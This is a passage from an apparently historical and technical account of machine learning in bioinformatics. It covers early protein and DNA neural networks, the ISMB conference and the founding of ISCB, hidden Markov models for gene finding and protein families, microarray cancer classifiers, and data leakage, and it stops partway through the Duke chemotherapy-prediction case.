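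These frequencies contain information that a single sequence lacks. Related proteins usually keep the same fold as their sequences diverge, so a position where only water-repelling amino acids occur is probably buried inside the protein, and one where almost any amino acid occurs is probably on the surface. The window was still short, but the fold of the entire protein had influenced which substitutions survived at each position in the window.

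Using aligned sequences of related proteins as input raised accuracy by six to eight percentage points. The complete system combined several networks and reached 70.8% accuracy on water-soluble proteins. It also produced a confidence score for each position, and accuracy was above 82% for the half of its predictions with the highest scores. Rost and Sander used sevenfold cross-validation on 130 protein chains, then tested the system on 26 proteins whose structures had only recently become known. AlphaFold, the structure predictor Google DeepMind developed decades later, also uses aligned sequences of related proteins as input.

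### Networks for DNA

Other groups applied neural networks to DNA. Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and a colleague worked on promoters, the regions where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA. They translated biologists' rules about promoters, much like those in an expert system, into the connections and starting weights of a network, then adjusted the weights through training. Chan compares the results on 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. This hybrid made 4 errors, an ordinary network made 8, and the best method designed by hand made 12. ID3, which learns a tree of yes-or-no style questions from examples, made 19, so learning from data did not guarantee an improvement over hand design. Chan adds that the hand-designed method may not have been tested on the same sequences.

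Neural networks sometimes did only slightly better than good statistical methods on the same task. Fox and Rawlings describe a 1993 study by Mark Craven and Shavlik on recognizing DNA that codes for protein. The best conventional method was right 87.2% of the time, and the best network given the raw sequence was right 87.45% of the time. A network given statistical measures of the sequence reached 89.15%, so most of the improvement came from measures biologists already knew to use.

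Søren Brunak and colleagues got one of the more useful results by accident. While training a network on 33 human genes, they noticed that its weights did not settle on some of the sequences. They checked the original publications and found discrepancies, including misprints, in three of the genes. A larger search through 241 sequences found nine more errors. They suggested that databases could use networks to proofread sequences, work that Margaret Dayhoff's group had done themselves.

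### Lawrence Hunter's list

By this time some of the people doing this work had begun to think of themselves as a community, and they used the name artificial intelligence. Lawrence Hunter finished a doctorate in AI at Yale in 1988, on a program for diagnosing lung tumours. Gibson (2012), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics in ISMB*, interviewed Hunter and other founders about what followed. Hunter found the tumour work depressing, because nearly all the patients died whatever the program concluded, and considered a job in computer animation, but in March 1989 joined the US National Library of Medicine as one of its first computer scientists. There Hunter compiled a database of AI researchers interested in molecular biology, taking names from papers and conference mailing lists.

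The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject at Stanford in March 1990. More than 150 people applied and over 75 came. Hunter wrote that biology appealed to them because it offered large amounts of machine-readable data, problems of about the right difficulty, answers that experiments could check, and research money that did not come from the military. The speakers presented neural networks, expert systems, grammars and methods borrowed from computer vision. One of the vision-based programs found a gene that expert biologists had overlooked in a sequence they had analysed.

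Hunter then used the database to invite people to a two-day workshop, with money from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Gibson dates it to November 1991 and lists 36 participants, including Stormo. The International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB) dates what appears to be the same meeting to 1992 in the history on its website. The participants decided that a real field needed a journal, a conference, a summer school and a scientific society.

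The first Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology (ISMB) conference met from 6 to 9 July 1993 at the National Library of Medicine in Bethesda, just before the national AI conference in nearby Washington. Over 200 computer scientists and biologists from 13 countries attended, according to its organizers, Searls, Shavlik and Hunter (1994), in *The First International Conference on Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology*. AAAI, the library, the US Department of Energy and the Biomatrix Society sponsored the conference, and AAAI's press published the proceedings. The tutorials included introductions to AI for biologists and to molecular biology for computer scientists, according to Human Genome News in *First International Conference on Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology* (1993).

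The same year, AAAI Press and MIT Press published *Artificial intelligence and molecular biology* (Hunter, 1993), a book with the same title as Hunter's magazine article. It collects twelve chapters, starting with Hunter's own primer on biology for computer scientists. Three of the systems it describes are neural networks, as a notice in *Book reviews* (1994) points out, and others use simulation or methods from linguistics.

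By 1993, researchers applying AI to molecular biology used the term "AI" to include a good deal of statistics. *Current Research In Artificial Intelligence and Molecular Biology* (Clark, Rawlings and Parsons, 1993) lists hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks, both probabilistic models, among the AI technologies at ISMB. In the 1970s, researchers had not usually described statistical methods such as Dayhoff's as AI.

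### How the conference outgrew the label

The founders disagreed about the name from the beginning. David Searls, one of the three organizers, told Gibson that they avoided "AI" in the title because "our focus wasn't on machine intelligence". They wanted to apply AI methods to biology, and chose "for Molecular Biology" over "and Molecular Biology" to make that clear. Hunter remembered that they also chose "intelligent systems" because they expected laboratory robots to be a large part of the subject. The argument over the name continued until at least 1996. Russ Altman, who organized the second conference, thought the name was brilliant because it suggested software that could make discoveries, not just process data.

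Alfonso Valencia, a later president of the society, placed the turning point at the third conference, in Cambridge in 1995. In his view, the conference had been a computer science meeting until then, and in Cambridge everyone realized that progress would require more attention to biology. This is one person's memory from 17 years later, but the society's early decisions are consistent with his account.

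The society began because the organizers had to move the conference's money from one host university to the next each year. In 1996 they agreed to form an independent body, with Hunter as president, and in early 1997 they incorporated it as the International Society for Computational Biology. Several banks were reluctant to open an account for a scientist who had a $30,000 cheque and whose official address was a cabin in the woods. At the conference in Greece that year, the board wrote a mission statement that commits the society to understanding living systems "through computation" and does not mention artificial intelligence or intelligent systems.

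The founders of the new society chose a broad name because they wanted members from both ISMB and a rival conference, RECOMB, which had grown out of the mathematical study of algorithms, the tradition of sequence alignment. Hunter recalled "a certain amount of mutual disdain" between the two groups. RECOMB's researchers thought the ISMB researchers were tinkering, while the ISMB researchers thought RECOMB's proved theorems that no biologist would use. The society invited prominent RECOMB researchers onto its board.

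By 2004 the conference had over 2,000 participants and had to run talks in parallel for the first time. Chris Rawlings, who had helped organize the Cambridge meeting, remembered this as controversial because many people wanted to stay closer to the old format of AI conferences, in which everyone went to every talk.

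## Probabilistic models of genes and protein families, from 1994

The perceptron of 1982 and the protein networks that followed it processed one fixed-width window at a time. But genes differ in length, and related proteins gain and lose amino acids as they evolve, so a window that lines up with one protein may not line up with its relatives. Speech recognition engineers had used hidden Markov models to solve a similar problem, since people say words at different speeds. According to a review by Eddy, these models reached computational biology in the late 1980s, and biologists began using them for protein families a few years later.

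### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that moves between states and emits letters. The states are hidden because only the letters appear in the sequence. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each state to each other state, and emission probabilities give the chance that a state emits each letter. The next state depends only on the current one, which is what "Markov" refers to.

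The small model below has two states, "gene" and "non-gene", and is equally likely to start in either. Its invented numbers exaggerate the tendency of genes in many genomes to contain more C and G than the surrounding DNA.

| State | A | C | G | T | Next state non-gene | Next state gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-gene | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gene | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

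Suppose the sequence is TACG. One possible path is non-gene, non-gene, gene, gene. Its probability is the product of the starting probability, the four emission probabilities and the three transition probabilities: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.00104. A four-letter sequence has 16 possible paths, and for a thousand letters the number of paths has more than 300 digits.

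The forward algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the paths without listing them. For each letter and each state, it stores the total probability of all paths that produce the sequence up to that letter and end in that state. The Viterbi algorithm also stores one value for each letter and state, but that value is the probability of the most likely path.

| Letter | Forward, non-gene | Forward, gene | Viterbi, non-gene | Viterbi, gene |
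|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.074 | 0.0065 | 0.072 | 0.0045 |
| C | 0.00673 | 0.0053 | 0.00648 | 0.00288 |
| G | 0.00066 | 0.00218 | 0.00058 | 0.00104 |

For the "gene" entry at the letter A, the process could have come from non-gene (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02) or stayed in gene (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045). The forward algorithm adds the two and multiplies the sum by 0.1, the chance that the gene state produces an A, which gives 0.0065. The Viterbi algorithm multiplies only the larger number by 0.1, which gives 0.0045. Both algorithms use dynamic programming, as Needleman–Wunsch alignment does.

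Adding the two forward entries in the last row gives the probability of the whole sequence, 0.00284. To find the best labelling, a program starts from the larger Viterbi entry in the last row and traces back through the choices that led to it. This places TA outside the gene and CG inside it. After three letters the best path was still non-gene throughout (0.00648 against 0.00288), so the final G changed the label of the C before it.

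The best path accounts for only 37% of the total probability. A program can run a matching calculation from the other end of the sequence and combine the two results to get the probability that each letter belongs to the gene. For the four letters here, those probabilities are 0.23, 0.31, 0.69 and 0.77.

If biologists have already labelled the training sequences, they can set the model's parameters by counting. If not, they can use Baum–Welch training, which starts with guessed parameters and uses them to calculate expected counts, which can be fractions. In the example, the gene state produced an expected 0.23 of a T, 0.31 of an A, 0.69 of a C and 0.77 of a G, for a total of two letters. Its new probability for G is 0.77/2, or 0.38 instead of 0.4. The expected number of moves from non-gene to gene is 0.58 out of 1.77 opportunities, so the probability of that move rises from 0.1 to 0.33.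 The program repeats the calculation with the new parameters until they stop changing. No round makes the training sequences less probable, but the final parameters may be better than similar values without being the best overall.

### Profile models of protein families

David Haussler's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, designed a hidden Markov model for families of related proteins. They circulated a first version as a technical report, *Protein Modeling Using Hidden Markov Models* (1992), and Krogh, Brown and colleagues published the full account in *Hidden Markov Models in Computational Biology* (1994). Baldi, Chauvin and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and presented it to a machine-learning audience.

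The model is a row of positions, one for each place in the protein that most members of the family share. Each position has a match state, which generates one amino acid using probabilities specific to that place, and a delete state, which generates nothing, so a protein can skip that place. Insert states between the positions generate extra amino acids and can repeat.

A substitution matrix gives the same score to leucine aligned with methionine wherever the pair occurs, whereas a profile can favour leucine at one position and allow almost any amino acid at the next. Its gap penalties also vary by position. If the chance of skipping a position in the protein's core is 0.01, the penalty is −log₂(0.01), or 6.6. In a loose loop at the surface, where the chance might be 0.2, the penalty is 2.3. Needleman and Wunsch had to choose a single gap penalty by hand, but Krogh and colleagues estimated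 these values from the proteins.

They mainly tested the model on globins, the family that includes haemoglobin and myoglobin. They trained it on 400 unaligned sequences, starting with the same probabilities at every position. To avoid poor solutions, they added random noise and reduced it over ten rounds. They also adjusted the model's length, removing any position that more than half the proteins skipped and adding positions where more than half had insertions. After about twenty attempts, each taking around an hour on a workstation, they kept the model that gave the training sequences the highest probability and refined it. It had 147 positions. Its alignment agreed closely with one that other researchers had built using the proteins' three-dimensional structures. The two alignments differed in a region that varies widely among globins, and differed more around two helices further along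 the chain.

They then searched a protein database. Longer proteins always have lower probabilities, so they compared each protein with others of similar length. With a cutoff of five standard deviations, the search missed 2 of 628 globins and picked up essentially no other proteins. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the 628 include the training sequences and both misses were among the 231 globins kept for testing. The test was also fairly easy, since more than two-thirds of the collection were alpha and beta chains of haemoglobin, so most test proteins had close relatives in the training set.

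A second search was for protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Its results included nine guanylyl cyclases, proteins of another type that have a region closely resembling a kinase but in which nobody had detected kinase activity. The model had correctly identified a family resemblance, but that did not establish what the proteins do.

### HMMER and Pfam

Sean Eddy's HMMER software made profile models a routine tool, and the Pfam database applies them to thousands of families. *The Pfam protein families database* (Paysan-Lafosse, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pfam builds each entry. Curators choose and align a representative set of sequences, called the seed. HMMER turns the alignment into a profile and searches a large protein collection with it. A curator sets a cutoff for each family to keep out false matches, and every region that scores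 above it joins the family.

Because the seed sequences are already aligned, the program can estimate most of the probabilities by counting the amino acids at each position. However, a model trained on too few sequences can overfit. When Krogh and colleagues trained models of a short calcium-binding motif on between 5 and 400 examples, those trained on the smaller sets fitted their own examples well but new ones badly. The problem largely disappeared at about 100 examples. Many families have far fewer, so the software combines the counts with prior knowledge of which amino acids usually occur together at a position.

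Pfam grew from 18,259 families in release 33.1 to 21,979 in release 37.0. In its reference collection, 76.3% of the proteins match at least one family, although the matched regions cover only 48.8% of the amino acids. A match gives biologists a first idea of what an unstudied protein might do, but they learn very little from a match to one of the many families of "domains of unknown function".

### GENSCAN and the search for human genes

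Genes are harder to find in human DNA than in bacterial DNA because introns split the coding sequence into pieces. Many early programs looked for splice sites or coding regions separately. In *Prediction of Complete Gene Structures in Human Genomic DNA*, Burge and Karlin (1997) combined the parts of a gene in one probabilistic model called GENSCAN.

GENSCAN has 27 states, one for the DNA between genes and 26 for the parts of a gene, such as promoters, exons and introns, with a separate set for each DNA strand. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, a state that repeats with a fixed probability produces short stretches more often than long ones, which doesn't match the lengths of real exons. GENSCAN instead draws a length for each part from a suitable distribution and then generates a sequence of that length. An intron can fall between two triplets or interrupt one after its first or second letter,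 so the model has three kinds of intron to keep track of the reading frame.

Inside exons, the probability of each letter depends on the five letters before it and on its place in the triplet. At the start of an intron, the model allows for dependencies between positions, which the table in the first section ignored. Two positions there, one in the exon and one in the intron, usually contain a G. When the intron's G is missing, the exon's G is present 97% of the time, compared with 78% when the intron's G is present. Five of the 1,254 training sites lacked both.

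Burge and Karlin estimated most of the parameters from 380 human genes whose structure was known. On a standard test set of 570 vertebrate genes, GENSCAN found 78% of the real exons with both ends exactly right, and 81% of the exons it predicted were exactly right. The next best program that relied on the DNA alone, FGENEH, scored 61% and 64%. Some of the test genes overlapped with the training set. But Burge and Karlin had excluded from training any gene whose protein was more than 25% identical to one in two smaller test sets, and GENSCAN did about as well on those, finding 79% and 76% of exons.

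Getting every exon in a gene right is much harder. GENSCAN did so for 243 of the 570 test genes, or 43%. Burge and Karlin wrote that this figure almost certainly overstated its real accuracy, because the test genes were short and averaged only 4.6 exons. GENSCAN did correctly predict all 22 coding exons of one gene, which encodes the pump that acidifies the stomach.

GENSCAN gives a probability for each exon it predicts, calculated in the same way as the 0.23 to 0.77 in the example above. Of the 917 exons with a probability above 0.99, 98% were exactly right. Of those between 0.50 and 0.75, 54% were right, as were 30% of those below 0.50. Biologists could therefore tell which predictions were worth testing in an experiment.

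Its mistakes are easiest to see in a longer piece of DNA. Burge and Karlin ran it on 117,000 letters of human chromosome 12, where experiments had found six genes. GENSCAN predicted eight:

- Two of the known genes came out fused into one.
- One gene had an extra exon, and another had the wrong starting point.
- One of the three additional predictions was probably a pseudogene, a defunct copy of a working gene.
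- Another resembled a worm protein, but there was no evidence that human cells use it.
- The last matched known fragments of human RNA, so it was probably a real gene that the experimenters had missed.

The model also cannot represent overlapping genes, and it gives one structure per gene even though cells often splice the same gene in several ways. Burge later helped develop a successor, GenomeScan. *Computational Inference of Homologous Gene Structures in the Human Genome*, by Yeh, Lim and Burge, describes it as combining this kind of model with similarity to known proteins.

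### Sampling new sequences

Profile models and GENSCAN are generative models in the technical sense. Krogh and colleagues introduce their profile as "a structure that generates protein sequences by a random process". The process starts at the beginning of the row, chooses a transition at random, adds an amino acid if the new state is a match or an insert, and continues until it reaches the end. Burge and Karlin likewise describe GENSCAN as a procedure that generates DNA by choosing a state, drawing a length, filling in the letters and choosing the next state. To annotate real DNA, they use Bayes' rule to find the most probable arrangement of genes given the sequence.

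Profile models were described as generators before generative AI became popular. In *Machine Boss*, Silvestre-Ryan, Wang and colleagues (2020) class them as "generators" and regular expressions, which are fixed search patterns, as "recognizers". They add that for many purposes the distinction depends only on which sequence one calls the input and which the output. Their software can sample sequences from such models, and HMMER's hmmemit program does the same for any profile.

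But biologists mostly used these models to recognize and annotate existing sequences. Krogh and colleagues list statistical modelling, database searching and alignment as uses, and do not mention making new proteins.

There was good reason not to expect these models to generate working proteins. A globin sampled from the 1994 profile would be about the right length, have plausible amino acids at nearly every position, and typically score well against the profile. But it would lack the right combination of amino acids. Krogh and colleagues acknowledge that their model is at best a "first order" description and does not easily capture correlations between positions that are far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein.

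Suppose that positions 30 and 100 touch inside the folded protein, with room for one large amino acid and one small one. Half the family has phenylalanine (large) at position 30 and alanine (small) at position 100, and the other half has the reverse. The profile records only that each position is phenylalanine half the time and alanine half the time, so when it is used to generate proteins, the two positions are filled independently. A quarter of the samples will have two phenylalanines, which do not fit, and another quarter will have two alanines, which leave a hole. With ten such pairs, only one sample in 1,024 will have one large and one small amino acid in every pair.

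A hidden Markov model carries information forward only through its current state, which at position 100 does not indicate which amino acid the model produced at position 30. A designer could track a choice between two possible amino acids by duplicating all the states in between, but tracking ten overlapping pairs of positions this way would require 1,024 copies. Protein language models can learn such long-range dependencies without a separate state for every combination.

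This weakness matters much less for recognition. The profile gives the same score to a protein with two phenylalanines as to one with the correct pair, but evolution has removed most proteins that do not fold, so such proteins rarely appear in databases. The profile only has to distinguish real globins from other real proteins. A model can therefore be very good at recognizing a family but poor at designing new members of it.

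Sequences sampled from GENSCAN would fall even further short of real genes. They would contain exons, introns and splice signals in a permissible order, but each letter of coding sequence would depend on only the five before it, fewer than the six needed to encode two amino acids. The encoded protein would be close to a random chain, with no reason to expect it to fold.

### Where these models are still in use

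Profile models are still in everyday use. Rajković, Beracochea and colleagues (2026), in *HMMER web server*, report about 500,000 searches a year on the public server alone, and say HMMER's core algorithms have been stable since version 3. They call profile models the "method of choice" for classifying protein families systematically, because a user can see which positions matched and how likely the match is to be chance. Eddy co-wrote the paper, so this is partly the developers' view of their own tool, but Pfam still relies on it, which supports their view.

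The best neural networks are now clearly more accurate at recognizing distantly related proteins. *ET-Pfam* (Duarte, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 16,343 test proteins, chosen to be no more than about 25% identical to the training proteins from the same family. The table shows how often each method failed to identify the right family.

| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| BLAST | 34.9 |
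| ProtCNN, a single neural network | 34.2 |
| Profile hidden Markov models | 29.3 |
| ProtENN, a group of such networks | 18.1 |
| Best single network using a protein language model | 12.9 |
| ET-Pfam, ten such networks combined | 7.0 |

A single network trained directly on the sequences did worse than the profiles. The improvement came from combining networks and from giving them the output of a protein language model. A network is also trained on all the families together, while each profile is built from only one. Duarte and colleagues built new profiles from the training proteins because an earlier comparison had used Pfam's own alignments, which included the test proteins. This removed a source of data leakage, but the new profiles lacked the benefit of the curators' alignments. Nearly every test protein belonged to a family in the networks' training data, so the comparison gives little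 evidence of how often they would assign a family to a protein that belongs to none.

Pfam uses both profile models and neural networks. Its curators have worked with Google researchers, now at Google DeepMind, on networks that label proteins the profiles miss. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* explains that the developers of ProtENN, the first of these networks, trained it on about a million of the seed sequences behind Pfam's profiles. The networks therefore depend on families that people defined with the older method. Paysan-Lafosse and colleagues report that the latest version raised coverage of the main protein database by 8.8 percentage points, to 85.8%. They expect such networks to replace profile models in the coming years, but note that Pfam had already used three approaches in three years and that none was an obvious choice.

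The difference between neural networks and Markov models is smaller for bacterial genes. Sommer and Salzberg (2021) compared Balrog, a neural network, with Prodigal and Glimmer3, two widely used programs based on Markov models. Across 30 bacterial genomes with an average of 2,289 known genes, Balrog found an average of 2,248, Prodigal 2,250 and Glimmer3 2,245. Balrog predicted 11% fewer additional genes than Prodigal and 30% fewer than Glimmer3. Sommer and Salzberg take this to mean fewer false predictions, which is plausible but hard to confirm, because it is almost impossible to prove that a stretch of DNA is not a gene. A more practical advantage is that Balrog does not need retraining for each new genome.

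Neural networks have replaced hidden Markov models more completely in nanopore sequencing, where a machine pulls DNA through a tiny pore and software works out the letters from changes in an electric current. Silvestre-Ryan and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks do this better than hidden Markov models. They also note that developers train such networks with a method based on the forward–backward algorithm, which Baum–Welch training also uses.

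## Gene-expression classifiers for diagnosis, from 1999

Gene finders such as GENSCAN work on DNA, which is almost the same in every cell of a person's body. A muscle cell and a blood cell differ mainly in which genes they use. In the 1990s biologists learned to measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and by 1999 they were training classifiers to diagnose cancers from these measurements.

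### What a microarray measures

The amount of RNA a cell has copied from a gene shows roughly how active the gene is. Biologists call this activity gene expression. A microarray is a small chip with thousands of spots, each carrying short strands of DNA that match one gene. Researchers extract RNA from a tissue sample, make copies that carry a fluorescent dye, and wash them over the chip. The copies stick to the spots they match, and a scanner measures how brightly each spot glows. The result for each patient is a list of several thousand numbers, one per gene.

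A study might have thousands of genes but only a few dozen patients, which makes overfitting very easy. On a plot of two genes' expression levels, a straight line can separate three patients into ill and healthy, whichever of them are ill, unless the three points lie in a row. Similarly, 37 genes are almost always enough to separate 38 patients. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the genes are related to the disease. The 1982 perceptron had the same problem, because it had more weights than examples.

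### Telling two leukaemias apart

Acute leukaemia has two main forms, acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) and acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). They look alike under a microscope but need different drugs. In the 1990s, hospitals relied on several laboratory tests and an experienced specialist to tell them apart. In *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (1999), Golub, Slonim and colleagues tried to distinguish them from gene expression alone. They measured 6,817 genes in bone marrow from 38 patients, 27 with ALL and 11 with AML.

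They gave each gene a weight according to how well it separated the two groups:

weight = (mean in ALL − mean in AML) / (standard deviation in ALL + standard deviation in AML)

A gene's weight is large if its activity differs a lot on average between the groups and varies little within them. Some genes will have large weights by chance, so the researchers shuffled the diagnoses 400 times and recalculated the weights each time. With the real diagnoses, 709 genes had weights above 0.30, meaning they were more active in ALL, compared with a median of 173 when the diagnoses were shuffled. The two leukaemias clearly differed, but chance alone could account for about a quarter of the genes above that cutoff.

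The classifier used 50 genes, 25 more active in acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL) and 25 more active in acute myeloid leukemia (AML). Each gene's vote is its weight times the distance between the new patient's value and the midpoint of the two group means. The weight is the difference between the means divided by the sum of the standard deviations. Suppose a gene averages 0.5 in ALL and −1.2 in AML, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.5. Its weight is 1.7/1.2, or 1.42, and the midpoint is −0.35. A patient with a value of 0.65 is 1.0 above the midpoint, so the gene contributes 1.42 votes for ALL.

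The program adds up the votes for each side and divides the difference between the totals by their sum. With 30 votes against 10, this "prediction strength" is 0.5, and the program returns a diagnosis. With 30 against 20, it is 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the program labels the case uncertain.

In cross-validation on the 38 patients, the classifier diagnosed 36 correctly and classified two as uncertain. Golub and colleagues then tested it on 34 new patients. It gave a diagnosis for 29, all of them correct, and classified the other five as uncertain. The paper reports 100% accuracy, but this excludes the uncertain cases, and 85% of all 34 new patients received a correct diagnosis. The test was fairly demanding, since the new samples included blood as well as marrow, and some came from laboratories that prepared them differently. But the two leukaemias were easy to tell apart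 by gene expression, and classifiers using anywhere from 10 to 200 genes did equally well.

The researchers also used clustering, an unsupervised method, to divide the 38 patients into two groups without using their diagnoses. One group contained 24 patients with ALL and one with AML, and the other contained ten with AML and three with ALL. In this case, clustering could have revealed the distinction between ALL and AML even if no one had known about it.

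Predicting the effect of treatment was much harder. Of 15 adults with AML, eight had not responded to chemotherapy and seven had stayed in remission for years. Golub and colleagues found no clear pattern that separated the two groups, though they noted that the sample was small. They still called predicting drug response and survival the most important use of the technique.

Doctors had diagnosed one patient with AML, although the cells looked unusual. The classifier produced very few votes for either leukaemia, and the most active genes included several typical of muscle. A genetic test then showed that the patient had a muscle cancer, and the doctors changed the treatment.

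### Support vector machines and random forests

Other groups soon tried more elaborate classifiers on the same kind of data. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Suppose one gene has values of 1 and 2 in two healthy samples, and 5 and 6 in two tumours. Any threshold between 2 and 5 separates them, and a support vector machine sets it at 3.5, halfway across the gap. Only the samples at the edges of the gap, 2 and 5, determine the threshold, so changing the 6 to 60 would not move it. These samples are called "support vectors". With thousands of genes, the boundary is a flat surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the principle is the same. Tarca and colleagues explain that the user also sets a penalty for samples on the wrong side, because real classes often overlap, and that a mathematical substitution called a kernel allows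 curved boundaries. One early use was to distinguish 40 colon tumours from 22 samples of normal colon tissue by the activity of 2,000 genes.

A random forest combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is gene A above 3?". Each tree is trained on a random resample of the patients, and the gene for each test is chosen from a few picked at random. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and a majority vote cancels many of them out. In 2018, David Capper and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a random forest that classifies brain tumours. They trained it on 2,801 samples, using arrays that measure chemical tags on DNA rather than gene activity. When they applied it to 1,104 new cases, pathologists changed about 12% of the original diagnoses.

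The choice of classifier often mattered less than the way researchers chose the genes and measured the error.

### How random data can seem predictive

Suppose a computer invents data for ten patients, five of whom responded to a drug and five of whom did not. For each patient, it labels each of 1,000 genes "high" or "low" at random, with equal probability, so no gene contains any information about the drug.

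Each gene has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being high in all the responders and low in all the others, and the same chance of the reverse. About two of the 1,000 genes should therefore match the responses perfectly. A researcher who searches all the data for the best gene will probably find one of them, and might then run a cross-validation on that gene alone. In each round, nine patients are enough to learn the rule "high means responder", and the rule correctly predicts the tenth patient's response. The researcher reports no errors in ten rounds, but the rule will be right only half the time on new patients.

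The researcher's mistake was to choose a gene because it matched all ten patients, including the one that cross-validation leaves out. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the gene again in every round, using only the nine training patients. About four genes will match those nine perfectly. Whether any one of them also matches the tenth patient is a coin toss, so the estimated error is about 50%, as it should be.

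More patients reduce the problem. With 20 patients, a perfect match is very unlikely, but about 12 of the 1,000 genes will still match the responses, or their exact opposite, in at least 16 patients. A classifier that combines several such genes can look very accurate.

This error, called selection bias, is a form of data leakage. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that it had affected well-known results. They reanalysed the colon data and the leukaemia data from Golub's group, first choosing the genes using all the patients, then repeating the analysis with the genes chosen separately in each round of cross-validation. They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples to remove any real link between the genes and the labels. Fisher's rule, in the table, is an older classifier that also draws a flat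 boundary.

| Data and classifier | Error, genes chosen once on all samples | Error, genes chosen again in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Colon, Fisher's rule | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia, Fisher's rule | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon with shuffled labels, support vector machine | close to 0% | 40–45% |

The figures in the middle column come from the best small sets of genes, with three genes in the first two rows and 128 in the last. The shuffled data are the clearest demonstration, because a support vector machine appeared to predict random labels almost perfectly.

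Golub and colleagues had avoided this mistake. According to a note in their paper, they repeated the whole process "from scratch" for each patient left out, including the choice of the 50 genes. Their separate test set was a further safeguard. But several groups that later used their data reported error rates near zero with only two or three genes, and Ambroise and McLachlan traced those rates to selection bias.

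### Leakage in published research

Researchers were still making the same mistake more than twenty years later. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* (2025) reassesses a published test that predicted early birth from gene expression in the mother's blood. The researchers concluded that leakage had probably inflated the test's accuracy, because the original team seemed to have chosen genes using the full dataset. They also report making the same mistake in their own validation study, which they noticed only when a reviewer of an earlier version pointed it out. A 2026 review, *Biomarker-based machine learning for malignant transformation in oral potentially malignant disorders*, names three genomic studies in which researchers selected genes before cross-validation.

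How much the error matters depends on the data. Recent studies measure its effect with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome* (2026) analysed 465 records with and without the error. Choosing features on all the data raised the AUC by about 0.041 over the correct procedure, which gave about 0.71 and missed 123 of 278 positive cases. In *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, the same mistake raised the AUC from 0.737 to 0.773.

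These increases are far smaller than the one in the shuffled colon data. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured many kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets, most of them with far more examples than features. Choosing features too early made almost no difference on typical data, but it raised the AUC by an average of 0.018 in the 49 datasets with the most features relative to examples. Most microarray studies also have many features relative to examples. The increase also depends on the classifier. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added random features to eight datasets and found that the same error raised the AUC by about 0.025 for logistic regression but only 0.007 for random forests. This is probably because the forests ignored more of the useless features.

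Selection bias is only one kind of leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight. For example, researchers may have no test set, or may put different samples from the same patient into the training and test sets. In one study, a model could use a patient's blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields and counted 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. In genomics, one group of reviewers found that researchers had chosen features using the training and test data together in 23 of 41 papers.

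These counts do not show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered existing reviews rather than a random sample of papers. They think the true number is much higher, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. Most of the affected fields are medical. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that this is partly because medical researchers check one another's work more carefully. A paper with leakage may still have reached the right conclusion, but its accuracy figures are not good evidence for it.

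### The Duke University trials

The most damaging case involved more than leakage. In late 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient, a question Golub and colleagues had failed to answer. They started with a standard panel of lab-grown cancer cells whose responses to every common drug were already public. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant cells, found the genes whose expression differed most between them, and trained a classifier on those genes. They reported that the classifiers also predicted how patients responded.

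Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, so two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce it. They first sent questions to Duke on 8 November 2006, according to the National Academies, about two weeks after the paper appeared online. They could not reproduce the results, and by June 2007 the correspondence had broken down. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes how they worked backwards from the published figures to infer what the Duke group must have done, an approach they call "forensic bioinformatics".

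For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke paper reported a test on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The study that supplied the data listed 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant ones, almost the reverse. A classifier trained on reversed labels would recommend the drug to the patients it was least likely to help. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

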